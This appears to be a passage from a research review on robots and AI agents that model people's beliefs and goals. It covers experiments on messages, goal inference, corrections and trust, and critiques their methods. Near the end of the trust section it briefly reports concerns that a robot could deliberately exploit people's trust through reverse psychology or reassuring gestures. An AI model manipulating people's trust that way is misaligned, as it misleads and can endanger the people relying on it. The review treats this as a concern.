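expected actions without the message − expected actions with the message > 1.5

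Suppose the person reaches for the second of two kinds of shellfish when the recipe needs the first. If she has the recipe wrong, she will waste four actions fetching, cutting, placing and throwing away the wrong one. If the program gives this a probability of 0.7, showing her the recipe should save 0.7 × 4 = 2.8 actions, so the robot shows it. At a probability of 0.3 the expected saving is only 1.2 actions, so the robot stays silent and waits to see what she does next. If she is wrong about a recipe that nobody is making, a message saves nothing, however sure the program is of her mistake. (The full method gets these numbers by simulating what she might do after each possible message.)

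*Theory of Mind based Communication for Human Agent Cooperation* (Buehler and Weisswange, 2020) had introduced the rule a year earlier with a simulated person walking through a small grid world. She wrongly believes that a door is open and isn't sure where she is. An observer can tell her about the door, her position or the goal. Each message again carries a penalty of 1.5, and each of her moves carries a penalty of 1. In this example, the choice of message matters as well as its timing, because a fact is worth the interruption only if it would change her route.

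### The expert behind the robot

The program was too slow for the sushi kitchen, where people acted about every two seconds, because it needed about eight seconds to compute one step on a single processor core. In a preliminary study, the researchers slowed the game down to one action every eight seconds. This gave participants time to think, so they made fewer errors, the errors were less predictable, and the robot had less to help with.

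The main experiment was therefore a Wizard of Oz study. In the assisted trials, the paper's first author watched the state of the kitchen and the gaze data and sent the messages by hand, following the rule as closely as possible. The arm chose its kitchen actions automatically.

Buehler and colleagues ran the program on recordings of the trials to check how well the expert had stood in for it. The program would have sent a similar message at about the same time in 74% of the cases where the expert sent one. Some of the expert's other messages were unnecessary or late. In other cases the program was slower to detect a problem, mostly during short runs of errors. Overall, the program would have sent messages more often than the expert did, and fewer of them would have come after a problem had already developed.

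So the experiment shows what an expert achieved with the rule, and the program might have done better or worse. The program's slowness is probably temporary, since eight seconds on one core in 2021 leaves a lot of room for improvement. The program would also have spoken more often than the expert, which matters more because participants never experienced messages at that rate.

### What the messages changed

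Fourteen people took part, most with a technical background. After some practice, each did one trial with the messages and one without, in random order. The recordings contain 8,515 actions and 587 human errors. The researchers attributed 481 of these to problems of awareness, such as a wrong belief about a recipe. The rest probably came from pressing the wrong button or confusing colours.

Participants made significantly fewer errors with the messages (p = 0.014). Results were similar for the time per order and the number of extra actions. The researchers had to allow for practice, because people improved a lot between the first trial and the second. Those who had the messages first improved less when the messages stopped, and some got worse.

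The messages also helped people recover from false beliefs. Bühler's (2022) doctoral thesis on this line of work, *Theory of mind and information relevance in human centric human robot cooperation*, reports that people recovered "much earlier" with such help. The sushi paper measures recovery by the number of related errors in a row, not in seconds. These runs were shorter with the messages, but some long ones remained. Questionnaires suggested that this was partly because some participants had trouble understanding the messages.

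The researchers also asked whether the signals came too often or were annoying. Seven people reported high acceptance, three reported medium acceptance, three were undecided, and one gave no rating. This is encouraging for the expert's sparse messages.

The main weakness is that the robot in the comparison trial sent no messages at all. The result therefore shows that well-chosen information helps people who are struggling with a hard task, but not that providing it requires estimating their beliefs. A list of the six recipes on the wall might have prevented many of the same errors, and the experiment didn't include a robot that highlighted every change.

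### A comparison on recordings

Buehler and colleagues compared their rule with two alternatives, but only on recordings of the trials without messages. One alternative proposed the person's next one to five actions, but only after she made an error. The other tracked her beliefs as the full program did, but sent a message whenever she was probably wrong or unsure about something, even if it didn't matter at that moment.

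The researchers varied how readily each method sent messages, then counted the errors it could have prevented and the unnecessary messages it would have sent. Their own rule did clearly better than both alternatives. The people in these recordings often recovered from a mistake after a few actions, so a robot that reacted to every error would have interrupted them for little benefit.

Nobody in the recordings received a message, so the researchers had to assume what effect each message would have had. They assumed that information about a false belief would prevent all the remaining errors in that run, and that a proposed action would prevent an error it covered. These assumptions favour the methods that track beliefs. They are also optimistic, because some participants in the assisted trials didn't understand the messages.

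The comparison between the two belief-tracking methods is fairer, because both benefit from the same assumption. It suggests that to decide when to speak, a robot has to both track beliefs and work out which mistakes will cause the person problems. Devin and Alami's robot followed the same principle with fixed rules.

### Predicting where the person is going

A robot can also use its model of a person without communicating, by choosing its own work to fit theirs. This makes it easier to tell whether the model helps, because the person gets no extra information that could explain better results.

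*Goal Inference Improves Objective and Perceived Performance in Human-Robot Collaboration* (Liu, Hamrick and colleagues, 2018) tested such robots with 196 people online. Each participant controlled a figure on a scooter and shared the screen with a virtual robot. The pair had to visit five or six tasks as quickly as possible. Either partner could complete some tasks alone, but others needed both at once, and whoever got there first had to wait. The partners couldn't talk, and participants chose a task by clicking on it.

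Each participant worked with three robots, which used the same program to divide up the tasks so that the team would finish as soon as possible. The robots differed in when they learned which task the person had chosen. The fixed robot made a plan at the start and changed it only when it no longer worked, for instance because the person had done one of the robot's tasks. The reactive robot made a new plan whenever the person completed a task. The predictive robot made a new plan while the person was still on the way to a task.

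For half the participants, the predictive robot received the person's choice as soon as she clicked. For the others, it inferred the choice from her figure's movement, again with Bayes' rule.

The figure started off to one side before curving back on course, so the robot could guess wrong. Suppose tasks A and B are equally likely at first and the person has chosen A. Her first two steps curve towards B, and each has a probability of 0.4 if she is going to A and 0.6 if she is going to B. After both steps, the robot is 69% sure of B and plans around the wrong task. Then she turns and takes a step that has a probability of 0.9 if she is going to A and 0.3 if she is going to B. The probability of A rises to 57%, and the robot changes its plan.

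The robot that predicted the goal from movement was wrong 27% of the time overall, and as much as 41% in some task layouts, but it still helped. Teams finished 0.52 seconds sooner with the reactive robot than with the fixed one, and another 0.47 seconds sooner with the predictive robot. With a robot that knew the goal, they finished 0.69 seconds sooner than with the reactive one (p < 0.001 for each difference). So about half of the predictive robot's improvement over the fixed one came from replanning after each finished task, without any prediction. Its imperfect predictions gave about two thirds of the benefit of perfect ones.

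### Who did the work

The robots also differed in how much of the work they did. Over the whole experiment, each robot and its partner faced 39 tasks that either could do alone. The reactive robot completed 1.2 more of them than the fixed one, and the robot that inferred goals completed 4.0 more than the reactive one. The robot that knew the goals completed only 2.3 more than the reactive one, even though its teams were faster than those of the robot that inferred goals. Liu and colleagues suggest that the robot that inferred goals sometimes took a different task because it guessed wrong.

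Better predictions did reduce duplicated effort. The person and the robot went for the same task 18.1% of the time with the fixed robot, 14.6% with the reactive one, 8.6% with the one that inferred the person's goals and 1.5% with the one that knew them.

People noticed these differences, rating the reactive robot 0.72 points higher than the fixed one on a seven-point scale covering qualities such as trust, fluency and capability. Compared with the reactive robot, the one that inferred goals scored 0.91 points higher and the one that knew them scored 1.44 points higher. Participants' preference for the predictive robots grew during the experiment.

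This study comes close to comparing robots that differ only in whether they model the person, and the benefit clearly came from that modelling. The robots gave no advice, and the order in which people met them varied. But the model covered only the person's next goal. Everyone could see all the tasks, so nobody could have a false belief about where the tasks were, and the study can't show what tracking beliefs would add.

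It also made prediction easier than it would be for a physical robot, because a program moved the figure along a fixed type of curve, while a real person might stop or change her mind halfway. The researchers chose layouts in which they expected the predictive and reactive robots to perform differently, including some that should favour each, so the savings might be smaller or larger in everyday work. The timer also stopped while people chose their next task, so the results leave out any effect on their thinking time.

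### Hints in a memory game

*Enhancing Robot Assistive Behaviour with Reinforcement Learning and Theory of Mind* (Andriella, Falcone and Rossi, 2024) tested a Furhat, a talking robot head with an animated face, with visitors to a technology fair. The visitors played a memory game on a laptop, turning over two cards at a time to find 12 matching pairs, while the robot sat beside the laptop and gave hints. The robot was more a helper than a partner in joint action, but the study measured how well people played.

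Two programs produced the hints. The first decided whether to say nothing, name a row, name a column or point out a card. It used reinforcement learning, which means it learned by trial and error which choices earned the most reward. The reward was designed to keep the robot from interrupting players who were doing well and to make it help those who kept failing. The program was trained with a simulated player that had an imperfect memory. This player needed about 48 moves alone and 42 with the robot's help.

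The paper calls the second program theory of mind. It counted how often the player had turned over each card. If she kept turning over one shark, it assumed that she was looking for the other and gave her a hint about it. It also explained the hint, for example by saying that she had seen the shark several times and should remember where the matching card was. This is a simple rule about her likely intention. It doesn't represent what she remembers, though the counts probably give some indication of it.

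The analysis covers 56 people, half of whom played with this robot. The other half played with a robot that used the same learned program to decide how much help to give but didn't explain its hints. Its hints about the first card of a turn were random, but its hints about the second card pointed correctly to the match.

| Measure | With the theory-of-mind program | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Turns to finish | 55 | 58 |
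| Time to finish | 159 seconds | 187 seconds |
| Help received per turn (0 = none, 2 = exact card) | 0.27 | 0.34 |
| Share of hints followed | 92% | 86% |
| Share of hints followed that led to a match | 30% | 24% |

Andriella and colleagues report that all these differences are significant. The players with the theory-of-mind program did better with less help, so the amount of help can't explain their advantage. They received less help because the learned program gave more hints to players who were failing, and the other group failed more often.

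They may have done better because of the explanations, as Andriella and colleagues acknowledge. Reminding a player that she has seen the shark before could help her even if the robot has no idea what she is looking for. The random hints are a bigger problem, because a player who follows one may turn over a card that tells her nothing useful. The robot that gave them may therefore have made some people play worse than they would have alone. A better comparison would give both groups the same well-chosen hints and explain them to only one group. A third group could get hints about any card they had already seen, regardless of what they seemed to be looking for.

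The statistics are also weaker than they look. The researchers ran ten tests without correcting for how many they ran, which makes a false positive more likely. They acknowledge this and call the study exploratory. The difference in turns (t = 1.71) reaches the usual 5% threshold only in a one-sided test, which looks for an effect only in the predicted direction. Times varied much more in the group without the theory-of-mind program, so a few slow players may account for much of the 28-second gap. The researchers also report an improvement in time per match, but this is the total time divided by the number of pairs.

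Participants rated the theory-of-mind robot higher for adapting to, predicting and recognising people's thoughts, but not significantly higher for social competence. Andriella and colleagues take these ratings as evidence that the experiment mainly varied theory of mind. But a robot that tells a player she has been struggling with the shark will seem to recognise her thoughts even if its hints are no better.

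### Helping in a video

*Proactive Robotic Assistance via Theory of Mind* (Shvo, Hari and colleagues, 2022) presents a system that reasons about beliefs in much more detail. In its kitchen example, a Pepper robot sees Alice put a bowl in one cabinet and leave. Bob then moves the bowl to another cabinet. When Alice comes back and takes out a can of soup, the robot infers that she wants to make soup and uses her beliefs to work out her plan, which would take her to the wrong cabinet for the bowl. The robot then looks for a plan that would work and a way to resolve the difference between that plan and hers.

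The robot can tell Alice where the bowl is or put it back where she expects it. If it puts the bowl back, her belief becomes true, and she may never know that it was false. The first version of the method also allowed a much less helpful solution, in which the robot could tell her that the bowl wasn't in the first cabinet and then move it somewhere else again. She and the robot would no longer disagree about whether either plan worked, but she would still have no bowl. The researchers therefore required the robot to leave her with at least one plan that works and that she believes will work.

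The researchers showed participants videos of three scenarios, involving the kitchen, a phone charger and a corridor. One group saw the robot with theory of mind and the other saw a robot without it. The published rank statistics imply that there were 80 participants, with 39 in one group and 41 in the other. The robot with theory of mind scored higher in every scenario for recognising, predicting and adapting to people's thoughts, and for being helpful (p < 0.001 each time). If we picked one participant at random from each group, the robot with theory of mind would have the higher helpfulness score in the kitchen scenario about 86% of the time, counting ties as half.

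These are large differences, but the videos don't show what the robot could do by itself. The program chose the robot's actions, but the researchers staged the handling of objects. They stopped recording to put the charger in its hand, closed a door for it, and supplied its voice because of bad acoustics. Viewers also only watched the robot help and didn't do the task themselves. They may have liked the help rather than the belief tracking behind it. In the kitchen video, a robot that told everyone who entered where the bowl was would have looked just as helpful.

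The researchers measured helpfulness in the task only with simulated people, who always believe what the robot tells them. In one set of problems, a simulated man looks for a medical kit in the wrong room. In some runs the robot also has false beliefs, and its advice can then prolong his search. In another set, he wants to tell one colleague a secret without another hearing it, but wrongly thinks the door between their rooms is closed. The robot should interrupt early in this case, because he can't take the secret back.

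### Tidying toys in the fog

*Bayesian Theory of Mind for False Belief Understanding in Human-Robot Interaction* (Hellou, Vinanzi and Cangelosi, 2023) tested a model of false beliefs on 500 simulated sequences of a toy-swapping game and demonstrated it on a Pepper robot with two actors, without a control condition. *Robot, Did You Read My Mind?* (Angelopoulos, Hellou and colleagues, 2025) reported an online experiment in which 110 people used an extended version of the model.

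Participants saw a virtual room with a ball and a teddy bear. Fog then hid the room while the toys changed places, so every participant had a false belief about which toy was on which side. Each participant then told a virtual robot whether to start with the object on the left or the right.

Each participant worked with one of four robots. The first considered both the participant's beliefs and desires. When it reached the toy, it told the participant that someone seemed to have moved the toys, and asked whether to pick up this one or go to the other. The second considered only beliefs, so it announced the swap but picked up the toy without asking. The third considered only desires. It went where the participant had sent it and announced that it was picking up the suggested object, although this was now the wrong toy. The fourth ignored both and went to the location the participant hadn't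 chosen.

Participants rated both robots that considered beliefs higher than the other two for transparency, which combined how well they understood the robot, how well they could predict it and how far it behaved as they expected. Both also scored higher than the fourth robot for apparent theory of mind. Adding desires to beliefs made no significant difference to either score. Participants trusted the robot that considered only beliefs more than the one that ignored both beliefs and desires. No other difference in trust was significant, so considering both did not significantly increase trust.

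The results show that people prefer a robot that mentions an important surprise to one that ignores it, but they don't show that the robot has to track beliefs, because every participant missed the swap. A robot that reported any object in an unexpected place would have said much the same thing to all of them. To test belief tracking, the study would have needed some participants who had seen the swap, and a robot that didn't mention it to them.

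The questionnaire also made the result more likely. One of its four questions about theory of mind was about how far the robot had helped participants understand changes in the environment, and only the two robots that considered beliefs mentioned any changes. The robots' explanations were scripted, and Angelopoulos and colleagues did not measure how quickly or accurately people worked with the robots.

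### The results side by side

The strongest evidence of better teamwork comes from Liu and colleagues, whose robots modelled goals. The sushi study comes closest to showing that modelling beliefs also improves teamwork, but a person rather than the robot did the modelling.

| Study | People and robot | Comparison | Task performance | Division of work or help | Ratings | Did modelling the person make the difference? |
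|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buehler and colleagues | 14 people, UR5 arm, hidden expert | No messages | Fewer errors and shorter runs of errors | No comparison | Acceptance high for 7 people, medium for 3 | Unclear, since information alone may have helped |
| Liu and colleagues | 196 people online, virtual robot | Robot that reacts only to finished tasks | 0.47 seconds faster when inferring goals | Robot did 4.0 more of 39 tasks | 0.91 points higher out of 7 | Yes, but only for goals |
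| Andriella and colleagues | 56 people, Furhat | Random first-card hints and no explanations | 55 turns against 58 | Less help per turn | Higher on three of four scales | Possibly, but explanations or bad hints in the other group could account for it |
| Shvo and colleagues | 80 viewers of videos, Pepper | Robot without theory of mind | Only with simulated people | No comparison | Higher on all four scales | Unclear, since viewers may have rated the help itself |
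| Angelopoulos and colleagues | 110 people online, virtual robot | Robots that ignored beliefs, desires or both | No measure | No comparison | Higher transparency when the robot considered beliefs | Unclear, since announcing every surprise could have the same effect |

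## Whether people accept a robot's corrections and trust it

A robot that correctly detects a person's false belief helps only if the person accepts the correction, and real people may trust what they saw over what the robot tells them. Some of the researchers discussed so far assumed that people would accept it. Shvo and colleagues' simulated people always believed the robot, and Buehler and colleagues assumed that the robot's messages would work when they ran their comparison on recordings.

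### Three balls and a secret swap

Hellou, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Can You Handle The Truth?*, tested this with 98 people at the University of Manchester. Each participant drew one of six slips, which gave an order for three coloured balls, such as green, blue, red. A Pepper robot had to find out the order. The experimenter put each ball in its own box while the participant watched, then swapped two of the balls after the participant left the room to fill in a questionnaire.

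Participants asked for the balls in the order on the slip, and the robot answered by pointing to a box. When a participant in one group of 50 disagreed because of the swap, the robot explained that they were mistaken about where the ball was, and they could accept or reject this correction. With the other 48 participants, it went along with what they said. An uncorrected mistake left the robot with the wrong order. For example, if the red and green balls had changed places, it took the order "green, blue, red" to be "red, blue, green".

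The robot tracked each person's belief with a Bayesian network, a set of variables joined by arrows that show which ones influence which. Each variable has a table of probabilities that depends only on the variables pointing to it, so the whole network follows from the tables:

P(all the variables) = product of P(each variable | the variables pointing to it)

This network has seven variables: where the person thinks the balls are, where they really are, which ball she asks for, the robot's last gesture, its next action, her reply, and her belief after the reply. Suppose she saw red, green and blue from left to right, and the experimenter then swapped red and green. She asks for green but rejects the left box when the robot points to it, because she thinks green is in the middle. Her belief conflicts with the real arrangement, so the network favours correcting her over pointing again. The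 researchers filled in the network's tables with simulated data covering every situation the robot might meet.

The network worked as intended, but only eight of the 50 people accepted the correction. The two groups didn't differ significantly in how much they trusted the robot's performance (p = 0.44) or its morals (p = 0.75), or in how warm (p = 0.75) or competent (p = 0.28) they found it. They also gave similar answers when asked whether the robot had taken their initial belief into account (p = 1.0), although only one of the robots had mentioned that their belief was wrong.

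Task performance differed slightly. Correcting people produced up to eight successes, among the few who listened, while complying produced none because the robot was bound to end up with the wrong order.

### Good reasons to reject a correction

A study of this size could have missed a modest effect on trust. With about 49 people in each group, it had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.57 standard deviations, and a smaller chance of detecting anything less. (The paper gives 0.25, but detecting a difference that small would take about 500 people.)

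The eight people who accepted the correction rated the robot's moral trustworthiness 1.75 points higher than the 42 who rejected it. Hellou and colleagues suggest that successful corrections may increase this kind of trust. But people chose whether to accept the correction, and some who accepted said that they already trusted technology. The robot could also get the order right only for those who accepted, which may have improved their opinion of it.

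A bigger limitation is that participants had no independent reason to believe the robot. They had watched the balls go into the boxes, nothing suggested that anyone had moved them, and they weren't supposed to look inside, so the researchers excluded one person who did. Some participants were "surprised and suspicious" when the robot corrected them, and others trusted the experimenter more than the robot.

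Some made-up numbers show why rejecting the correction could be sensible. Say a participant thinks there is a 5% chance that someone has moved the balls. She expects the robot to report a swap 90% of the time if there was one, and 20% of the time by mistake if there wasn't. After the correction, the probability of a swap should be:

0.05 × 0.9 ÷ (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.2) = 0.19

She should still think the robot is probably wrong. If she expected it to report a swap by mistake only 1% of the time, the same calculation would give a 0.83 probability that the robot is right, and she should believe the robot.

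Several participants said the robot would have been more persuasive if it had explained what might have happened. The researchers suggest it could say it saw the experimenter swap the balls during the questionnaire. This would give people a reason to think it wasn't guessing. In a kitchen, the woman could also taste what is in the jar, and people need much less trust in the robot when they can easily check its correction.

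The comparison between correcting and complying is fair because participants were randomly assigned, but it doesn't isolate the effect of belief tracking, because every participant missed the swap. The online study by Angelopoulos and colleagues had the same limitation, but its participants trusted a robot that announced a swap more than one that ignored their beliefs and desires.

### A robot that catches a liar

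The largest of the studies that found a gain in trust took place at a fantasy festival in Barcelona. In *Evaluating the Effect of Theory of Mind on People's Trust*, Rossi, Andriella and colleagues (2022) had 123 visitors play a guessing game with a TIAGo, a wheeled robot with an arm. Each visitor sat beside a second player who was secretly an actor.

The robot first guessed when a book such as *The War of the Worlds* was published. The visitor and the actor both knew the answer and gave the robot hints, but the actor always lied. The robot with theory of mind said it believed the actor had tried to mislead it. The other robot didn't notice. Half of each group saw the robot guess correctly, and the rest saw it guess wrong. After some small talk about books, meant to let the robot regain any lost trust, the visitor chose between two dates for another book. Whichever date the visitor chose,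 the robot said the choice was wrong and offered a chance to change it.

Visitors rated the robot's reliability and their faith in its ability to handle new situations, both on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Robot | Reliability | Faith |
|---|---|---|
| Noticed the lie, guessed correctly | 4.88 | 4.89 |
| Noticed the lie, guessed wrongly | 3.75 | 3.89 |
| Missed the lie, guessed correctly | 4.50 | 3.88 |
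| Missed the lie, guessed wrongly | 2.59 | 3.07 |

Noticing the lie raised ratings of both reliability (p = 0.011) and faith (p = 0.001). Among the robots that guessed wrongly, the one with theory of mind scored higher on both, so the ability seems to have softened the effect of the error. But Rossi and colleagues go too far when they conclude that it was considered more reliable than a robot that made no errors and lacked theory of mind, because it scored lower on reliability (3.75 against 4.50). The two were level on faith.

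However, the four versions did not differ significantly in how many people changed their answer when the robot disagreed (p = 0.25). Overall, 75.6% did. Only 30% of visitors had guessed the date correctly, and some of them gave up the right answer. In informal interviews, visitors who had guessed correctly said they felt deceived and resented it.

The robot's theory of mind was also staged. A hidden operator triggered its remarks from a script, which also included the lie it caught. Not everyone noticed the ability. Across all four groups, 41% thought the robot had recognised the lie, 29% thought it hadn't, and the rest weren't sure, though the answers differed significantly depending on whether the robot mentioned the lie.

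Three quarters of the visitors in Barcelona followed the robot, compared with only 16% of the corrected participants in Manchester. The visitors were probably much less sure of themselves, which could explain much of the difference. People in Manchester had seen where the balls went. Someone who has no idea which of two dates is right starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that she chose wrongly, rather than 5%. Under the same assumptions about the robot's accuracy as before, its disagreement should raise that to 82%. The two groups also differed in many other ways, including the robot they met and the mood of a festival.

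### What people read into a passed test

Other researchers have shown people a robot passing or failing a false-belief test and asked what they thought of the robot. In *Perception of Social Intelligence in Robots Performing False-Belief Tasks*, Sturgeon, Palmer and colleagues (2019) did this online with 60 people, using a video of a NAO, a small humanoid robot, giving a scripted answer to a version of the Sally-Anne task.

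People who saw the robot pass rated it as more intelligent and better at recognising, predicting and adapting to what others think, but not as more lifelike. Before the robot answered, 45 of the 60 participants expected it to pass, so most were ready to credit it with theory of mind on very little evidence. Those who saw it pass also rated it higher for recognising individual people and remembering who they are (p < 0.001), although the test requires neither ability.

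*When Would You Trust a Robot?* (Mou, Ruocco and colleagues, 2021) looked at whether such impressions affect people's decisions. Participants watched a video of Pepper passing or failing the test, then guessed the prices of household objects in person with the robot. It disagreed with them about eight objects, whatever they guessed. Participants who had seen it pass changed their answer 45% of the time, compared with 31% for those who had seen it fail.

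This evidence is weak because it comes from only 29 people, and the reported p-value of 0.047 fits only a one-sided test. A two-sided test would give about 0.095. The groups did not differ significantly in how much they said they trusted the robot. The paper also reports that the robot that passed seemed more credible (p = 0.003), but the difference was only about 0.15 standard deviations, which would not normally be significant with so few people. *Theory of mind improves human's trust in an iterative human-robot game* (2021), from the same research group, also reports a gain in trust.

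If the effect is real, it is a strange reason to change one's mind, because knowing where Anne will look for a cube is unrelated to knowing what a cereal bowl costs. Banks, a communication researcher at Syracuse University, found evidence that people who meet a humanoid robot for the first time judge its mind, morality and trustworthiness together, as a mental shortcut. The pattern became unstable when people met the robot in person, so videos may exaggerate it.

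A larger experiment found no gain in trust. In *The robotic mentalist* (Finkel and Krämer, 2022), 200 people at a German university read either that Pepper merely responded to stimuli, that it had beliefs and goals of its own, or that it also understood what other people believe. (The paper calls the last ability second-order, but it is first-order theory of mind under this report's definition.) Participants then had to predict how the robot would handle three picture stories, including a false-belief test, and couldn't continue until they got each answer right.

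Next, the robot asked them about someone they wanted to buy a present for and recommended three gift vouchers. A hidden operator ran the conversation, and everyone got the same recommendations. The robot's supposed abilities did not significantly affect how credible people found it, whether they would buy the vouchers, or whether they would give up points for its help in a quiz. They did affect how much empathy people saw in it, with average ratings of 3.1, 3.5 and 3.7 out of seven.

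Finkel and Krämer suspect that people judged the robot by the conversation rather than by what they had read beforehand. This seems likely, because the robot's replies showed no sign of the promised understanding. It thanked people for every answer and kept referring to "your target person" even after they had mentioned a name. Finkel and Krämer also note that 84% of participants thought the robot itself had chosen the vouchers. For half the participants, a company was supposedly behind the robot, and it recommended only that company's vouchers, yet this didn't significantly affect its credibility either, which a shop could exploit.

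### More trust or better-placed trust

Most of these studies treat more trust as a good result. But trust helps a person only if she relies on the robot when it is right and ignores it when it is wrong. A simple measure is the difference between two rates:

how well placed trust is = P(she accepts advice | it is right) − P(she accepts advice | it is wrong)

Suppose a person accepts half of a robot's right advice and half of its wrong advice. The difference between the two acceptance rates is zero. If a friendlier robot gets her to accept 80% of both, she trusts it more, but the difference is still zero. If she instead accepts 80% of the right advice and 20% of the wrong advice, the difference is 60 percentage points, and her trust is much better placed. But if the robot is right half the time, she still accepts only half of its advice overall, so a study that counted only acceptances would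 find no improvement over the first case.

None of the experiments described so far in this section reports this difference. In Manchester, every correction was right, so rejecting one was always a mistake. In Barcelona, the robot always disagreed, but the published analysis doesn't compare how often each version persuaded people who were right with how often it persuaded people who were wrong.

In an online study reported in *Exploring Theory of Mind for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Romeo, McKenna and colleagues, 2022), people worked with a robot to get through a maze. One version of the robot was neutral, one explained its reasoning in technical terms, and one imitated theory of mind. The third version influenced people's decisions and made their trust better match the robot's abilities.

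A maze suits this question because the partners can know different things. *The Role of Visual Perspective Taking in Human-Robot Collaboration* describes a related experiment with a small Vector robot, in which people see the maze from above while the robot sees it from inside and announces the possible routes at each junction. A robot that talks about what each partner can see might remind people that its own view is limited, and so help them decide when to overrule it. That may be why the imitation worked, but this is only a guess. Hellou and colleagues point out that Romeo's team used Wizard of Oz methods, so Romeo's study shows how a robot's way of talking can affect people but doesn't show whether a robot can model its partner.

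McKenna, Romeo and colleagues (2023) proposed a follow-up that would also measure how well people take another's perspective, in *Theory of Mind and Trust in Human-Robot Navigation*. This could matter because a person has to work out what the robot can see before she can tell which of its advice to doubt.

People can also misjudge a robot that seems to understand them. In *Cognitive Trust in HRI*, Manor, Cohen and colleagues (2025) had 80 students search for cubes outdoors with a Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot that a hidden researcher controlled. The robot either found useful cubes or mostly failed. It also either ignored the students or paid attention to them, following them, dancing when they succeeded and hanging its head when they didn't. Participants took these gestures as signs of understanding, though the gestures show attention, not theory of mind. One participant whose robot was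 attentive but mostly failed said, "It sensed me, it shows how sophisticated it is".

The students then solved nine visual puzzles. The robot recommended an answer to each by standing beside it, and five of its recommendations were wrong. All the students knew that the robot was still in training and might make mistakes. Among students whose robot had been bad at finding cubes, those with an attentive robot followed its wrong advice more often than those with an inattentive one (p = 0.05). They followed it about as often as students whose robot had been good at finding cubes. In interviews, 68% of students whose robot had been attentive but bad at the search expressed high trust in it, compared with 30% of those whose robot had been inattentive and bad at the search.

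Manor and colleagues suggest that a robot arm in a warehouse could use gaze and cheerful gestures to keep a worker's trust despite occasional errors. This may be harmless if the errors are minor and the robot is improving. If the errors are dangerous, the worker needs to become more careful after each one, and the gestures would make that less likely.

Seeming to have a mind may not matter this much in general. *Robot Mindreading and the Problem of Trust* (2020) cites a 2011 meta-analysis in which a robot's performance had the largest influence on trust, and argues that nobody yet knows whether attributing beliefs and desires to robots increases trust. The meta-analysis may have missed emotional trust, which rests on feelings about a partner rather than evidence of its reliability. In Manor's experiment, attentiveness raised emotional trust whether or not the robot was good at the search,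 while competence had no significant effect on emotional trust.

A robot that models people's trust could deliberately exploit it, as with the reverse psychology in *ToP-ToM*. *ToP-ToM* predicts that trust will collapse when people discover the deception. The resentment in Barcelona suggests that this concern is justified, although that robot had no strategy of its own.

### Judging theory of mind as a form of explanation

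When a robot tells someone that she is mistaken and why, it is giving an explanation, and researchers can ask whether that explanation is true. *Theory of Mind for Explainable Human-Robot Interaction* (Bauer, Gachot and colleagues, 2025) argues that theory of mind in robots should count as a form of explainable AI, the field that tries to make AI systems' decisions understandable. It should then have to meet that field's standards.

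Eight studies, including those by Mou, Shvo and Angelopoulos and their colleagues, were checked against seven criteria for explanations: that they be short, believable, available for every case, faithful to how the system really decided, stable when the input changes slightly, consistent across similar cases, and practical to compute. All eight had tested whether people found the robot believable, but none had examined whether what it said matched its actual reasoning.

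The scoring is crude because it counted any study with human participants as having assessed brevity and believability, and any study with at least 100 participants as having assessed stability and consistency. The number of participants doesn't show whether an explanation would change if a cup moved two centimetres. A robot can also use theory of mind without explaining anything, as when it uses the woman's beliefs to put the sugar where she expects it.

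The point about faithfulness still holds, because ratings can't show whether a robot's remarks reflect what it has modelled. In Barcelona, the robot said it believed the actor had misled it, but an operator had triggered the remark from a script. People gave that robot higher ratings. In Manchester, the robot's corrections came from a network that represented what people believed, but most of those people didn't believe the robot.

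## Whether it helps people who work with software agents

Theory of mind is easier to test in software than in robots because researchers can switch off one part of a program without changing the rest, and they don't need a hidden expert to make up for slow planning. *Mutual Theory of Mind in Human-AI Collaboration* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compared a language model agent with its theory of mind switched on and off, in a study with 68 people. Theory of mind was mutual only in the teams where the agent's was switched on.

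### Making burgers with GPT-4o mini

The game is a version of Overcooked set in a ring-shaped kitchen, where a person and an agent make three kinds of burger from bread, lettuce and beef. They earn 15 to 25 points for each burger they serve and lose 10 for a wrong dish or a missed order. Beef left in the pan too long catches fire. As in the soup kitchens, everything is visible, which leaves little room for false beliefs. But the agent still has intentions to infer, because all three burgers need bread and picking some up doesn't show which order a player is working on.

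The agent ran on GPT-4o mini, a small language model that OpenAI released in 2024. Fixed rules controlled most of its moves, and the language model adjusted them every 25 steps of a 500-step game, for instance by giving one order priority. Every 75 steps, the theory-of-mind module read the history of the game and wrote a short description of the person's habits and advice on adapting to them. In one example, it wrote that the person seemed to go for the most urgent orders, liked to prepare the bread first, and might not follow the agent's suggestions. The agent used this description to decide what to do and what to say. With the module off, the agent still had the history but no description.

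The researchers first paired both versions of the agent with a teammate that followed fixed rules. The agent averaged 136 points with the module and 115.5 without it. Zhang and colleagues call this a significant improvement but report no statistical test. Each version played only ten games, and the scores varied so much that a gap at least this large would occur about 12% of the time if the module had no effect.

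### The same agent with people

The researchers then divided people into four groups. In one group, both the person and the agent could send messages. In another, only the person could, in a third, only the agent could, and in the last, neither could. People chose from 11 ready-made messages, mostly requests for an item, while the agent wrote its own in fewer than ten words. Everyone played three games with each version of the agent. They knew only that there were two kinds, in different colours.

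| Who could send messages | Score without the module | Score with the module |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 177.2 | 180.8 |
| Only the person | 175.6 | 168.5 |
| Only the agent | 168.5 | 169.7 |
| Both | 163.8 | 165.0 |

The module made no significant difference in any group. Across all 68 people, average scores were 0.2 points lower with it. These figures use each person's best game out of three, which reduces the influence of unlucky games and early mistakes. But using best games could hide a benefit if the module mainly prevented disasters, such as a fire in the only pan, because that would improve people's worst games and hardly affect their best ones.

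One explanation for the missing gain is that people adapt. The rule-based teammate couldn't change its habits, so only the agent could adjust. Human participants reported watching the agent and changing their own behaviour to fit, which may have left the module little to add. Carroll and colleagues suspected something similar when self-play agents did better with people than their simulations had predicted. Alternatively, the gain with the rule-based teammate may have been luck.

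The module slightly changed how the partners shared the work. The agent's share of the key steps in making burgers rose by about two percentage points (p < 0.001, d = 0.17), but this didn't improve the score.

People's feelings changed more. With the module on, they agreed more strongly that the agent understood them (p < 0.001, d = 0.34) and slightly more strongly that they understood the agent (d = 0.18). Many said they felt understood when the agent complemented their actions instead of repeating them. The ratings therefore probably reflect real differences in how the agent behaved, not just how it talked, especially as one group saw no messages. However, Zhang and colleagues concluded from people's comparisons of the two agents that participants couldn't accurately identify which one understood them better.

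### Messages that cost more than they gave

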